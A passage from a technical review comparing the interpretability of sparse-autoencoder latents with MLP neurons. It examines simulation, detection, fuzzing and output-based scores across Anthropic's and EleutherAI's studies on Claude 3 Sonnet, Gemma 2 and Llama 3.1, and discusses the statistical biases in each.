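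The rule may well apply to latents and neurons at different rates. When the description of a latent is narrow and wrong, nothing in the excerpts may fit it, and the scorer will predict zero for every token. A vague description of a neuron that fires on half of all tokens is more likely to produce scattered guesses. But guesses unrelated to the true activations would also score near zero. If the 540 tokens were independent, such guesses would score within about 0.08 of zero 95% of the time, but tokens from the same excerpt are not independent, so the real scatter would be wider. The rule therefore affects the shape of the two distributions more than the difference between their averages.

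### Weighting the excerpts by how common they are

Half of the scored excerpts come from a unit's activation intervals, although a latent is almost never active in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues accepted this imbalance in their main results because a purely random sample would contain too little activity to measure the correlation accurately. In an appendix, they corrected for the imbalance with importance weights.

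A token from a random excerpt has a weight of 1. A token from an excerpt in interval i has the weight

w_i = d · p_i

where d is the share of all tokens on which the unit fires and p_i is the share of its non-zero activations that fall in that interval. The near misses take the weight of the top interval.

If a latent fires on one token in a thousand and 2% of its activations are in the top interval, each token in a top excerpt has a weight of 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, so 50,000 of them equal one random token. The ten random excerpts contain 90 tokens, with a total weight of 90. The other 450 tokens have a total weight of about 0.02, or 0.025% of the overall weight. For a neuron that fires on 46% of tokens and has the same spread across intervals, those 450 tokens would have about 10% of the overall weight.

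Because inactive text carries so much weight, false alarms greatly lower a latent's score. The table below illustrates this by comparing two descriptions of units that are simply on or off, for which Spearman and Pearson correlations are equal. The first description fits every token that activates the unit, but also 1% of the other tokens. The second fits only half of the activating tokens and has no false alarms.

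| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | Complete, with 1% false alarms | Half complete, no false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10%, as in a sample rich in active text | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.1%, a latent in ordinary text | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 46%, a neuron in ordinary text | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Weighting reverses the order of the two descriptions for the latent but has no comparable effect for the neuron. Bricken and colleagues raise the same concern, that the weighted score favours descriptions that are too restrictive and heavily penalises even a small rate of false alarms.

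When Anthropic's researchers applied the weights, many latents scored very close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed relatively little. They suggest that neurons are active often enough in random text for it to test both what a description includes and what it excludes. The latents' lead therefore comes from samples enriched with active text, and the weighted scores do not clearly support it. Cunningham and colleagues found that latents scored higher than neurons on random fragments alone, but they used only fragments in which activation varied.

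Bricken and colleagues report that latents typically activate on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so they should be at zero on at least 99.9% of tokens in truly random text. Yet the average latent was at zero on only 88% of the tokens in its random excerpts, and the median was about 91%. Either these excerpts contained far more latent activity than ordinary text does, or the latents scored were much denser than the typical range suggests. These excerpts determine almost the whole weighted score for a sparse latent, so that score may not be a good estimate of performance on ordinary text either.

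### The result in the one-layer model

The main dictionary has 4,096 latents and was trained on the activations of the model's 512 neurons. The researchers excluded 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, which left 3,636.

On the unweighted test, Claude explained and predicted the latents' activations significantly better than the neurons'. Bricken and colleagues plot both distributions but do not state an average or a median, so the paper does not give the exact size of the difference. Latents also scored higher than neurons in their blinded human ratings and in a separate test on output tokens.

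The exclusions favor the latents somewhat. Few of the ultra-rare latents seemed interpretable on inspection, and Bricken and colleagues regard them as artifacts of training. If all 292 had scored zero, the average over the latents that fire at all would have been 7% lower. That drop is too small to overturn a large lead, but the reported average covers only a selected part of the dictionary.

A less important flaw in the pipeline was that Claude sometimes failed to mark where its final description began. The scorer then received Claude's full reasoning, which could include specific words from the excerpts. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of latents, so if anything it would have raised the neurons' scores more. Units with these long explanations did not score significantly differently from the rest.

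Because the latents and neurons come from the same site, the result is good evidence that a dictionary can provide units that are easier to describe than the neurons it was trained on. But the dictionary does not capture everything the neurons do. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. As on Pythia, the interpretability scores do not account for this loss.

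A high score also does not show that a latent reflects something the model learned. Latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score on this test than latents from the trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later found a similar problem across a wide range of Pythia models.

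### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model has no later layers to use what its MLP computes, and its features are mostly simple. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

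Anthropic's researchers first compared latents with neurons by inspecting a random sample of 50 of each. They found the neurons significantly less interpretable, typically because the neurons fired in several unrelated contexts. They then scored 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons with the pipeline from the one-layer study, now using Claude 3 Opus as explainer and scorer.

Latents scored significantly higher on average. The paper again plots the scores without giving the averages. Samples of 100 are large enough to detect a substantial difference. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the averages would be about 0.08. But these samples are small for judging a dictionary with a million or more latents, because we can learn little from them about the rarer kinds.

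This result matters mainly because it extends the comparison to a large model and a stronger explainer. Templeton and colleagues found a clear gap between latents and neurons with Claude 3 Opus as the explainer. If neurons scored badly in 2023 only because GPT-4 and Claude 2 described them poorly, a better explainer should narrow the gap. It is unclear whether the gap grew or shrank, because there are no comparable figures for the earlier study.

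### Rating specificity from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a description fits the text on which a unit fires. This avoids predicting a number for every token. The scale runs as follows:

- 0: the description is irrelevant throughout the passage, relative to ordinary internet text.
- 1: it relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
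- 2: it relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the passage near that text.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

A polysemantic neuron should score poorly here, because passages its description doesn't cover will get low ratings. As expected, the latents' activations got significantly higher ratings than those of neurons in the previous layer. The paper shows the distributions only as a plot.

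The rating measures what Templeton and colleagues call specificity, which is whether the description fits when the unit fires, but not sensitivity, which is whether the unit fires when the description fits. A latent that responds only to one bridge might still get high ratings with the description "bridges", because the rater never sees text about other bridges, on which the latent is inactive. This mistake can lower the simulation score if the test excerpts mention other bridges. Templeton and colleagues explain that sensitivity is hard to measure because doing so requires an unbiased way of generating text about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages.

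#### How much should weak activations count?

That latent prompted a dispute about sampling. Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 of its activations, and the strongest were almost all references to the bridge. Ratings fell as the activations weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that weak activations are by far the most common. Judging by eye from Anthropic's plot, it estimates that at least 90% of the latent's activations are in the weak part of the range, and that a typical text on which the latent fires is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's rubric.

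The same objection applies to the 60-excerpt test. Its evenly spaced intervals cover the whole range, which shows how a unit's meaning changes with activation strength, but they don't represent activations in proportion to how often they occur. If 90% of a latent's activations fell in the lowest interval, that interval would still supply only 2 of the 30 excerpts drawn from the range, or 7%. EleutherAI later drew its activating examples from deciles instead, which each contain the same number of activations and so show how a unit usually behaves.

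Templeton and colleagues reasonably care more about strong activations because these have the largest effect on the model. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and report that rounding them down to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. They also suggest that some weak activations represent related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks, rather than just noise.

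The better sampling rule depends on how the latent will be used. Examples from the top of the range are enough for someone who wants to amplify a concept in the model, but someone building a detector for code errors needs to know what the latent does at the detection threshold. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues more generally that a unit can pass one test of having a single meaning and fail another. For a comparison with neurons, it would help to report scores separately for each part of the range, because latents may outscore neurons at high activations but not at low ones.

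### Do the latents merely reproduce neurons?

High scores would be less interesting if dictionary learning had only picked out the model's most interpretable neurons. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activity correlated most with each of several hand-picked latents. The highest correlation was 0.18 for the base64 latent and only 0.1 for a Hebrew latent. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, examined the latents' directions more broadly. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of them, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4%, and the remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

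Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and correlated each with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They inspected some of the best matches by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the latent and the neuron. The latents also didn't correlate strongly with any single residual-stream dimension.

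*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that 0.3 is remarkably high. Its author assumed that Sonnet has about 240,000 earlier neurons and simulated unrelated activations, and the best correlation did not reach 0.02. A standard approximation gives a similar answer. With M independent neurons and N tokens, the largest chance correlation is about

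√(2 ln M / N)

which is 0.016 for 240,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens.

Latents and neurons are clearly related, as expected, because the MLPs write to the residual stream on which the dictionary was trained. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a latent's variance. If a latent were the sum of k uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each would be 1/√k, so a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to about 11 neurons contributing equally. The paper also gives 0.3 as an upper limit for the 82%, so many of the best matches may be much weaker.

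For comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and matched each latent to its nearest counterpart in the second model's dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72. Latents can therefore match those in another model's dictionary much more closely than most of Sonnet's latents match any of its own neurons.

The 82% figure for Sonnet counts every latent equally, however much it activates. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for a small Gemma model, few of the transcoder's latents matched a neuron, but those few accounted for more than half of all latent activation. The Sonnet figure makes it unlikely that the 100 random latents were mostly copies of neurons, but it does not measure how much of the dictionary's activity comes from latents that resemble neurons.

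### A difference in method or in site?

In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, the latents come from the residual stream but the neurons come from MLPs, a weakness the one-layer study avoided. The latents may have scored higher because dictionary learning finds better units, because the residual stream is easier to describe, or for both reasons.

The site could affect the scores for two reasons. The residual stream also carries the original token vectors, so a latent there could simply track which token is present, which is easy to describe and need not depend on any MLP neuron. Scores may also vary with depth, as they did for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the neurons come from earlier in the model than the latents. But Paulo and colleagues found only a slight advantage for residual-stream dictionaries over dictionaries trained on MLP outputs, so the site alone probably doesn't explain a large gap.

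Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for working on the residual stream. It is smaller than the MLP's hidden layer, so dictionaries take less compute to train and run. It may also help with what they call cross-layer superposition. A model may spread one feature over several MLP layers, and a dictionary trained on a single layer would then capture only part of it. The residual stream adds the layers' outputs together, so a dictionary trained there could recover the whole feature, apart from any contribution from later layers.

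Anthropic also explains why the relevant comparison is with neurons rather than residual-stream dimensions. The stream receives input from every earlier MLP, so the dictionary might just have rediscovered individual neurons, which researchers could have inspected directly without fitting it. The low correlations between latents and neurons are good evidence against this, and the latents' higher scores suggest that researchers would find them easier to describe than neurons.

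This defence justifies that practical choice but does not isolate the effect of dictionary learning. If features are spread across layers, any neuron is at a disadvantage because it belongs to only one layer, and part of the latents' lead comes from reading the sum of the layers' outputs. Repeating the design of the one-layer study on Sonnet would separate the two effects. Another option is to compare the residual-stream latents with principal components or random directions from the same layer, as Cunningham and colleagues did on Pythia.

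Neither Anthropic study equalised how often latents and neurons fire, and firing frequency affects how hard the test is. Paulo and colleagues later made neurons sparser before scoring them and still found that latents scored higher, though they used different models and a different kind of score.

Outside researchers cannot run the missing comparisons on Claude 3 Sonnet because the model is proprietary. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore tested Anthropic's broader claims with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic extraction of latents but struggled to distinguish thematically similar ones. A test that scores each latent separately can miss this problem because two latents with nearly the same description can both score well.

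## Detection and fuzzing: the comparison on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

The simulation score requires predicting a unit's activation on every token. In October 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI proposed the easier task of using a unit's description to classify text by whether the unit fires on it. They used scores from this task to compare latents with neurons in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike Anthropic, they published the medians and spread. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

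### From strength to a yes or no

Their argument for classification starts from sparsity. A latent's activation is zero on almost every token, so most of its variation should come from whether the latent fires rather than how strongly.

We can work out when this holds. Suppose a unit fires on a share p of tokens, and its non-zero activations have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A predictor that knows only when the unit fires, and answers μ there and zero elsewhere, accounts for the following share of the variance:

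R² = (1 − p) / (1 − p + σ²/μ²)

If p is tiny and σ is half of μ, the share is 80%. If σ equals μ, it is 50%, so the argument also depends on the non-zero activations being roughly similar in size. For a neuron that fires on 46% of tokens, like the average one in Anthropic's one-layer model, the shares are 68% and 35%. Classification therefore discards more information about a dense neuron than about a sparse latent.

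### How detection and fuzzing work

The worked examples in the scorer's prompt use the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

For detection, the scorer reads this description and five short passages with nothing highlighted. It labels each passage 1 if it predicts that the passage activates the unit, and 0 otherwise. A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0. Each passage has the same chance of being an activating one, independently of the other four, so the scorer can't use elimination. The detection score is its accuracy over all the passages for that unit.

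Fuzzing adds highlighting, and the scorer judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that fit the description. It should answer 1 only if every highlighted token fits. The prompt's five examples are:

| Subject of the passage | Highlighted words | Correct answer |
|---|---|---:|
| A Patriots tight end | tight end | 1 |
| Offensive line coaches | about; men | 0 |
| A defensive end at a press event | defensive; to the | 0 |
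| Running backs | running backs | 1 |
| The left side of a team's line | line; tackle; tackle; guard | 1 |

Paulo and colleagues make the incorrect fuzzing items by taking text that activates the unit and highlighting random tokens on which it is inactive. In principle, every fuzzing passage comes from the unit's activating text, and the scorer has to judge whether the right tokens are highlighted. Detection only tests whether the scorer can identify the right passages. A unit that stays highly active throughout passages about numbers, like some residual-stream dimensions in Pythia-70M, could do well on detection and badly on fuzzing. The pooled simulation score combines the ability to identify passages with the ability to identify tokens.

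The football example also shows how a scorer can lose points by taking a description literally. In the detection prompt, the correct answer is 1 for the passage about tackles and guards but 0 for the passage about a defensive end, although that is also a football position and the description doesn't explain the difference.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

Two other scores avoid asking a model for a verdict. Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one without instruction training, and measures how much the description helps it predict a passage. For a passage x and a description z, the gain is

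log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should give a larger gain on activating passages than on others. The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger gain than a randomly chosen non-activating one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the query and each passage into vectors, and the method ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The score is again an AUROC. Embedding scoring is the fastest of these methods. Using a model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. In most of the experiments on Gemma, descriptions of latents had a median embedding score of about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions.

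A fifth method, intervention scoring, concerns a unit's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues used only fuzzing and detection to compare latents with neurons.

### Cost and agreement

Google's published dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models contain tens of millions of latents, so the cost of scoring each one matters. Scoring one unit on 200 passages of 32 tokens requires 6,400 predicted activations with simulation. Detection or fuzzing requires 200 answers, which the scorer can give as 40 lists of five digits. Most of the running time is spent generating output, so shorter answers allow many more passages to be scored for the same money.

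Simulation also needs a fairly large scorer to give meaningful results, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Classification works with smaller scorers, but less well. With the same descriptions, replacing the 70-billion-parameter scorer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the median score for Gemma latents from 0.76 to 0.69 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.69 on detection.

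Paulo and colleagues compared simulation with four scores that take less compute, using 600 latents from four layers of Gemma. In the ICML version of the paper, the correlation with the simulation score was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection (an earlier version gives 0.70 for fuzzing). In the earlier version, fuzzing and detection correlated with each other at 0.73, and surprisal and embedding scores correlated with each other at 0.79. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated only weakly with simulation, at 0.20 and 0.33 respectively.

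This pattern makes sense for latents that fire on isolated tokens, because simulation and fuzzing scores depend on finding the right token, while a scorer can get full credit on detection by recognising the passage.

Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so fuzzing followed human judgement at least as well as the more expensive simulation did. Paulo and Belrose note that the people in the earlier work were not doing exactly the same task as the models, so we shouldn't read 0.69 as a ceiling on agreement. The correlations between scores come from latents alone, so they don't show whether fuzzing and simulation would agree on the size of the gap between latents and neurons.

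### Two hundred passages per unit

Paulo and colleagues took their 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text. They used Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to four bits per parameter, to both write and score the explanations. They calculated each unit's score from 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages.

Ten activating passages came from each decile of the unit's activation distribution, so the weakest decile counts as much as the strongest. Accuracy is usually lower in the weak deciles.

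One Gemma latent shows why descriptions written only from the strongest examples tend to score lower. It fires on words beginning with "buff", including "buffer", "buffet" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it described the latent as responding to the idea of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given a random sample of activating text, its description was broader and included film buffs and Buffy the television character. That description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

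A latent for food had the opposite problem. The random sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The top examples led to a description of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both. Neurons with several unrelated triggers might get such vague descriptions more often, but Paulo and colleagues tested the sampling rules only on latents.

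### What latents and neurons scored

The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of units in brackets. Paulo and colleagues don't say which activations they mean by "neurons". The last two columns rescale each median accuracy a to 2a − 1.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection | Fuzzing, rescaled | Detection, rescaled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131k latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
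| Gemma 2 9B, 16k latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
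| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Randomly initialised TopK dictionary | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so raw accuracies make poor descriptions look better than they are. Suppose a scorer uses the description to classify a share q of the passages correctly and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy a is q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2a − 1. Under this assumption, a typical description lets the scorer classify about half the passages without guessing for a latent in the larger Gemma dictionary, and about a fifth to a quarter for a top-32 neuron. For Llama, the shares are about 60% to 65% for residual-stream latents and 6% to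 10% for neurons.

In rescaled units, the gap between latents and top-32 neurons is 0.28 on fuzzing and 0.30 on detection for Gemma, and roughly twice as large for Llama, at 0.52 and 0.60. The ratio of latent to neuron scores differs more between the models, at two to three for Gemma and six to eleven for Llama, but it is unstable because the neuron scores are so close to chance.

The spreads also differ. In Gemma, a neuron at the upper quartile (0.70 on fuzzing) scores higher than a latent at the lower quartile (0.67). In Llama, the middle halves of the two distributions don't overlap. If the scores were roughly normal, a randomly chosen latent would outscore a randomly chosen neuron about four times in five in Gemma and well over nine times in ten in Llama.

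Even on Gemma, the gap in median score between latents and top-32 neurons was 0.14 on fuzzing and 0.15 on detection, larger than the effect of any pipeline change that Paulo and colleagues report for latents. The largest drop came from using an 8-billion-parameter model as both explainer and scorer, which lowered the medians by 0.09 on fuzzing and 0.07 on detection.

Leaving out rare latents could have biased the result. In the larger Gemma dictionary, about 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens. Describing and scoring a unit requires 140 activating passages (40 for the explainer and 100 for the scorer), so many of these latents probably dropped out. If they all did, and all would have scored near chance, the median over the whole dictionary would be just above the current lower quartile, at about 0.68 on fuzzing and 0.64 on detection. These medians would still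 be slightly higher than those for neurons.

Llama's neurons scored about the same as the latents of the random dictionary, whose sparsity Paulo and colleagues had matched to the Gemma dictionaries. Heap and colleagues likewise found that fuzzing and detection scores failed to separate trained from randomised models, so a high score may not show that a latent reflects something the model learned. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same pipeline and reports higher fuzzing and detection scores for transcoders than for SAEs, including on weaker activations.

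### Only the top neurons on each token

Detection and fuzzing require a threshold for counting a neuron as active. With a ReLU, that threshold can be zero, but Gemma and Llama use smooth activation functions, so their MLP neurons are almost never exactly zero and nearly every passage would count as activating. Paulo and colleagues therefore counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons there. They explain that their random dictionary had to be sparse for the sampling to work, and the same applies to neurons.

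The top-32 rule makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because it gives neurons an L0 similar to that of the latents. On average, 39 latents were active on each token in the smaller Gemma dictionary for the residual stream, and 43 in the larger one. If "neurons" means coordinates of the MLP's hidden vector, both models have 14,336 per layer, and each would fire on 0.22% of tokens on average. A latent fires on 0.24% of tokens on average in the smaller Gemma dictionary, but on only 0.03% in the larger one. The smaller dictionary is therefore the better match for the top-32 neurons. It leads them by 0.11 on both scores, while the larger one leads by 0.14 and 0.15.

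The rule probably also raises neurons' scores, because it removes the weaker activations on which their other triggers tend to appear. Scores fell when the cut-off moved from 32 to 256, as expected if neurons are less coherent at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar by testing how well a judge can tell one unit's activating passages from another's. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on their top activations, but noticeably worse on passages sampled from quantiles of the full distribution. Paulo and colleagues also sampled across the whole range, but only from the activations left after the cut-off. Their table has no row for unrestricted neurons, so it can't show how much the cut-off helped.

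In other ways, the rule may put neurons at a disadvantage. It selects neurons by how large their activations are compared with other neurons on the same token, rather than with their own usual level. A neuron with typically large activations might therefore be selected on unrelated tokens, while one with a small range might never be selected, even if it responds to a single clear concept. A neuron that ranks 33rd also counts as inactive, although its trigger may be present in the text. TopK dictionaries share this last problem, but their latents can adapt to the selection rule during training, whereas the model's neurons were trained without it.

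#### Which neurons?

It is unclear what Paulo and colleagues mean by neurons, which affects how much we can conclude from their result. The documentation of delphi, EleutherAI's library for this pipeline, points to a separate branch of code with the paper's scripts but doesn't define the neurons either. They could be coordinates of the MLP's hidden vector, which is the usual meaning, or coordinates of the MLP's output or of the residual stream, where Paulo and colleagues trained their dictionaries.

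If the neurons are hidden coordinates, they are a strong baseline, but the latents come from a different site. Output or residual-stream coordinates can come from the same site as the latents, but they are a weaker baseline. The choice also affects firing rates. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 residual-stream dimensions, so the top-32 rule would make each one active on 0.9% of tokens on average, almost four times the rate for latents in the smaller dictionary.

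### Why is the gap larger on Llama?

The rescaled gap between latents and neurons is larger on Llama than on Gemma, both because latents score higher and because neurons score lower. On detection, the gap is larger by 0.30, with 0.18 from the latents and 0.12 from the neurons. On fuzzing, it is larger by 0.24, with 0.10 from the latents and 0.14 from the neurons. Paulo and colleagues don't explain the difference, so what follows is conjecture.

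Dictionary width probably explains only a small part of the difference in scores. The table lists 262k latents for each Llama dictionary, twice as many as in the larger Gemma one. An eightfold increase in width on Gemma raised the medians by only 0.03 and 0.04, so a doubling might add about 0.01. The Llama width is slightly uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives 65k latents, but Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, a page for browsing EleutherAI's released dictionary, supports the table's figure of 262k.

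The test passages may have suited the Llama dictionaries better, because they came from RedPajama-v2, which EleutherAI also used to train those dictionaries. Google trained the Gemma dictionaries on other data. But when Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to Gemma's training data, the median detection score for the Gemma latents rose only from 0.74 to 0.76.

The choice of layers could matter more. Latents in Gemma's earliest layers scored lower than those in later layers. Neuronpedia's page for the Llama dictionary covers layer 23, well past the middle of the model. If the Llama units came mainly from later layers and the Gemma units from all depths, the Llama latents would have an advantage unrelated to the model. This would not explain why the neurons did worse.

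For the neurons, one possible cause is the token that marks the beginning of a text, where language models often have extremely large activations. Paulo and colleagues discarded this token when they wrote descriptions for Gemma, because its dictionaries had not been trained on it, but they mention no such step for Llama. If they kept it, some of Llama's neurons might have entered the top 32 mainly at the start of a passage, where the words don't explain the activation. Another possible cause is how negative activations were handled. Both models have gated MLPs, and ranking neurons by absolute activation would merge the unrelated triggers of a neuron's positive and negative activations. This would explain the difference only if it lowered Llama's scores more than Gemma's.

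Surprisingly, the larger Gemma dictionary and both Llama dictionaries have the same upper quartile, 0.86 on fuzzing and 0.85 on detection. Llama latents therefore score higher than Gemma latents in the middle of the distribution but not at the upper quartile. The scorer may impose a ceiling at about this level. The table may also contain a mistake, since another table in the paper gives a median of 0.74 with a middle range of 0.64 to 0.64, and a median can't fall outside that range.

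### Random text makes easy negatives

The non-activating passages for detection came from random text, so detection, like top-and-random sampling, often fails to penalize descriptions that are too broad. For example, a latent might fire on "bank" only when the word means the side of a river, while its description mentions only the word "bank". If the word occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the chance that it appears in at least one of the 100 non-activating passages is only about 27%, so the description would usually get a perfect detection score.

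Fuzzing doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it never tests the scorer on "bank" in the financial sense. All the items are passages about rivers, with "bank" highlighted in the correct ones and other words highlighted in the incorrect ones.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a latent from others with similar directions.

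The problem probably favours latents over neurons. If firings were independent, a latent active on 0.03% of tokens would fire in about 1% of 32-token passages, a top-32 neuron in 7% and a top-256 neuron in 44%. These figures again assume the neurons are MLP coordinates, and the true shares would be lower because real firings cluster. A description of a neuron that fires so often is more likely to fit some of the random non-activating passages by accident.

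As with Anthropic's weighted scores, false alarms matter far more for rare units when the test reflects ordinary text. A description that identifies 80% of activating passages and wrongly accepts 10% of the others has a detection score of 0.85 when the test contains equal numbers of each. In ordinary text, if the unit fires in 1% of passages, only 7% of the passages that the description accepts will activate it, compared with 86% if the unit fires in 44% of passages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) traces failures of explanation metrics on simple sanity checks to this kind of imbalance, and argues that the problem doesn't depend on the type of unit.

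Changing the proportions without correcting the score can let a scorer get well above 50% without using the description. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing dictionaries, adapted detection to 14 passages per latent, ten random and four activating. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. A score of 0.75 on that test is therefore barely better than always answering "no", while 0.75 in the table above is halfway between chance and a perfect score.

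The highlighting in fuzzing can give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that the current version of delphi always highlights the same position in its incorrect items, so a rule could find them without reading the description. This probably did not inflate Paulo and colleagues' results much, because their randomly assigned descriptions had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, and a scorer that relied on the highlighting alone would have done well with any description.

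Researchers have since built harder negative examples. Delphi can now search for non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones in meaning. It can also show them to the explainer to help it write a narrower description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each latent on up to 50 random inactive passages and, separately, on up to 50 inactive passages where a latent with a similar direction fires. It also has two models score each other's descriptions.

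Paulo and colleagues' comparison used only random negatives. Harder ones would probably narrow the gap between latents and neurons, at least on Llama, where the neurons' scores are already so close to chance that they can't fall much. The latents' scores could fall further, because latents in a wide dictionary often have close neighbours that a short description can't tell apart.

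## Scoring what a unit does to the model's output

All the scores so far measure how well a description predicts when a unit fires. Some units, like the Pythia-70M latent that promotes closing parentheses, are easier to describe by what they make the model write next. Another such unit, in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, has a detection score of only 0.6, and Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it. But it has a simple effect on the output, making the model produce words associated with reputation.

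Other units need a description of both what activates them and what they promote in the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a unit that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. A reader needs both facts to infer that the unit is about trade wars and bidding wars.

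Activation-based scores underrate units that have a coherent effect on the output but fire in unrelated contexts. This could bias a comparison against either neurons or latents, depending on which include more such units. A neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, every time it fires. It could therefore have one coherent effect even if it looks polysemantic from the contexts in which it fires. Latents from late in the residual stream may also be underrated, since the vector they decompose already contains much of the coming prediction. Activation-based scores can also be too high, because a unit that fires on one clear kind of text may have no recognisable effect on the output.

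### Predicting the promoted tokens

In a one-layer model, one can read a unit's direct effect from the weights. If the unit has direction d in the space of neurons, its effect on the score (or logit) of every token in the vocabulary is, apart from a final normalisation,

w = W_U W_out d

Here W_out is the MLP's second matrix, and W_U is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. For a latent, d is its column of the decoder matrix. For a neuron, d is 1 at that neuron and 0 everywhere else.

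Bricken and colleagues also used these weights to test the descriptions they had scored on activations. They gave Claude a description and 100 tokens, half of which the unit strongly promoted and half of which were random, and asked it whether each token would plausibly come next after the unit fired. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

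The medians are further apart, at 74% and 53%. On 100 tokens, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the typical neuron's result is indistinguishable from guessing. The neurons' average is higher than their median because some neurons scored much higher than the rest.

The output scores are partly independent evidence for the latents' lead, because the dictionary was trained only to reconstruct the neurons' activations, without access to W_out or W_U. Regularities in the text could produce latents that fire on recognisable text, but could not by themselves make those latents promote recognisable tokens. Training also adjusted each neuron's output vector directly, while a latent's effect is a weighted sum of many such vectors, so one might have expected the neurons to score higher.

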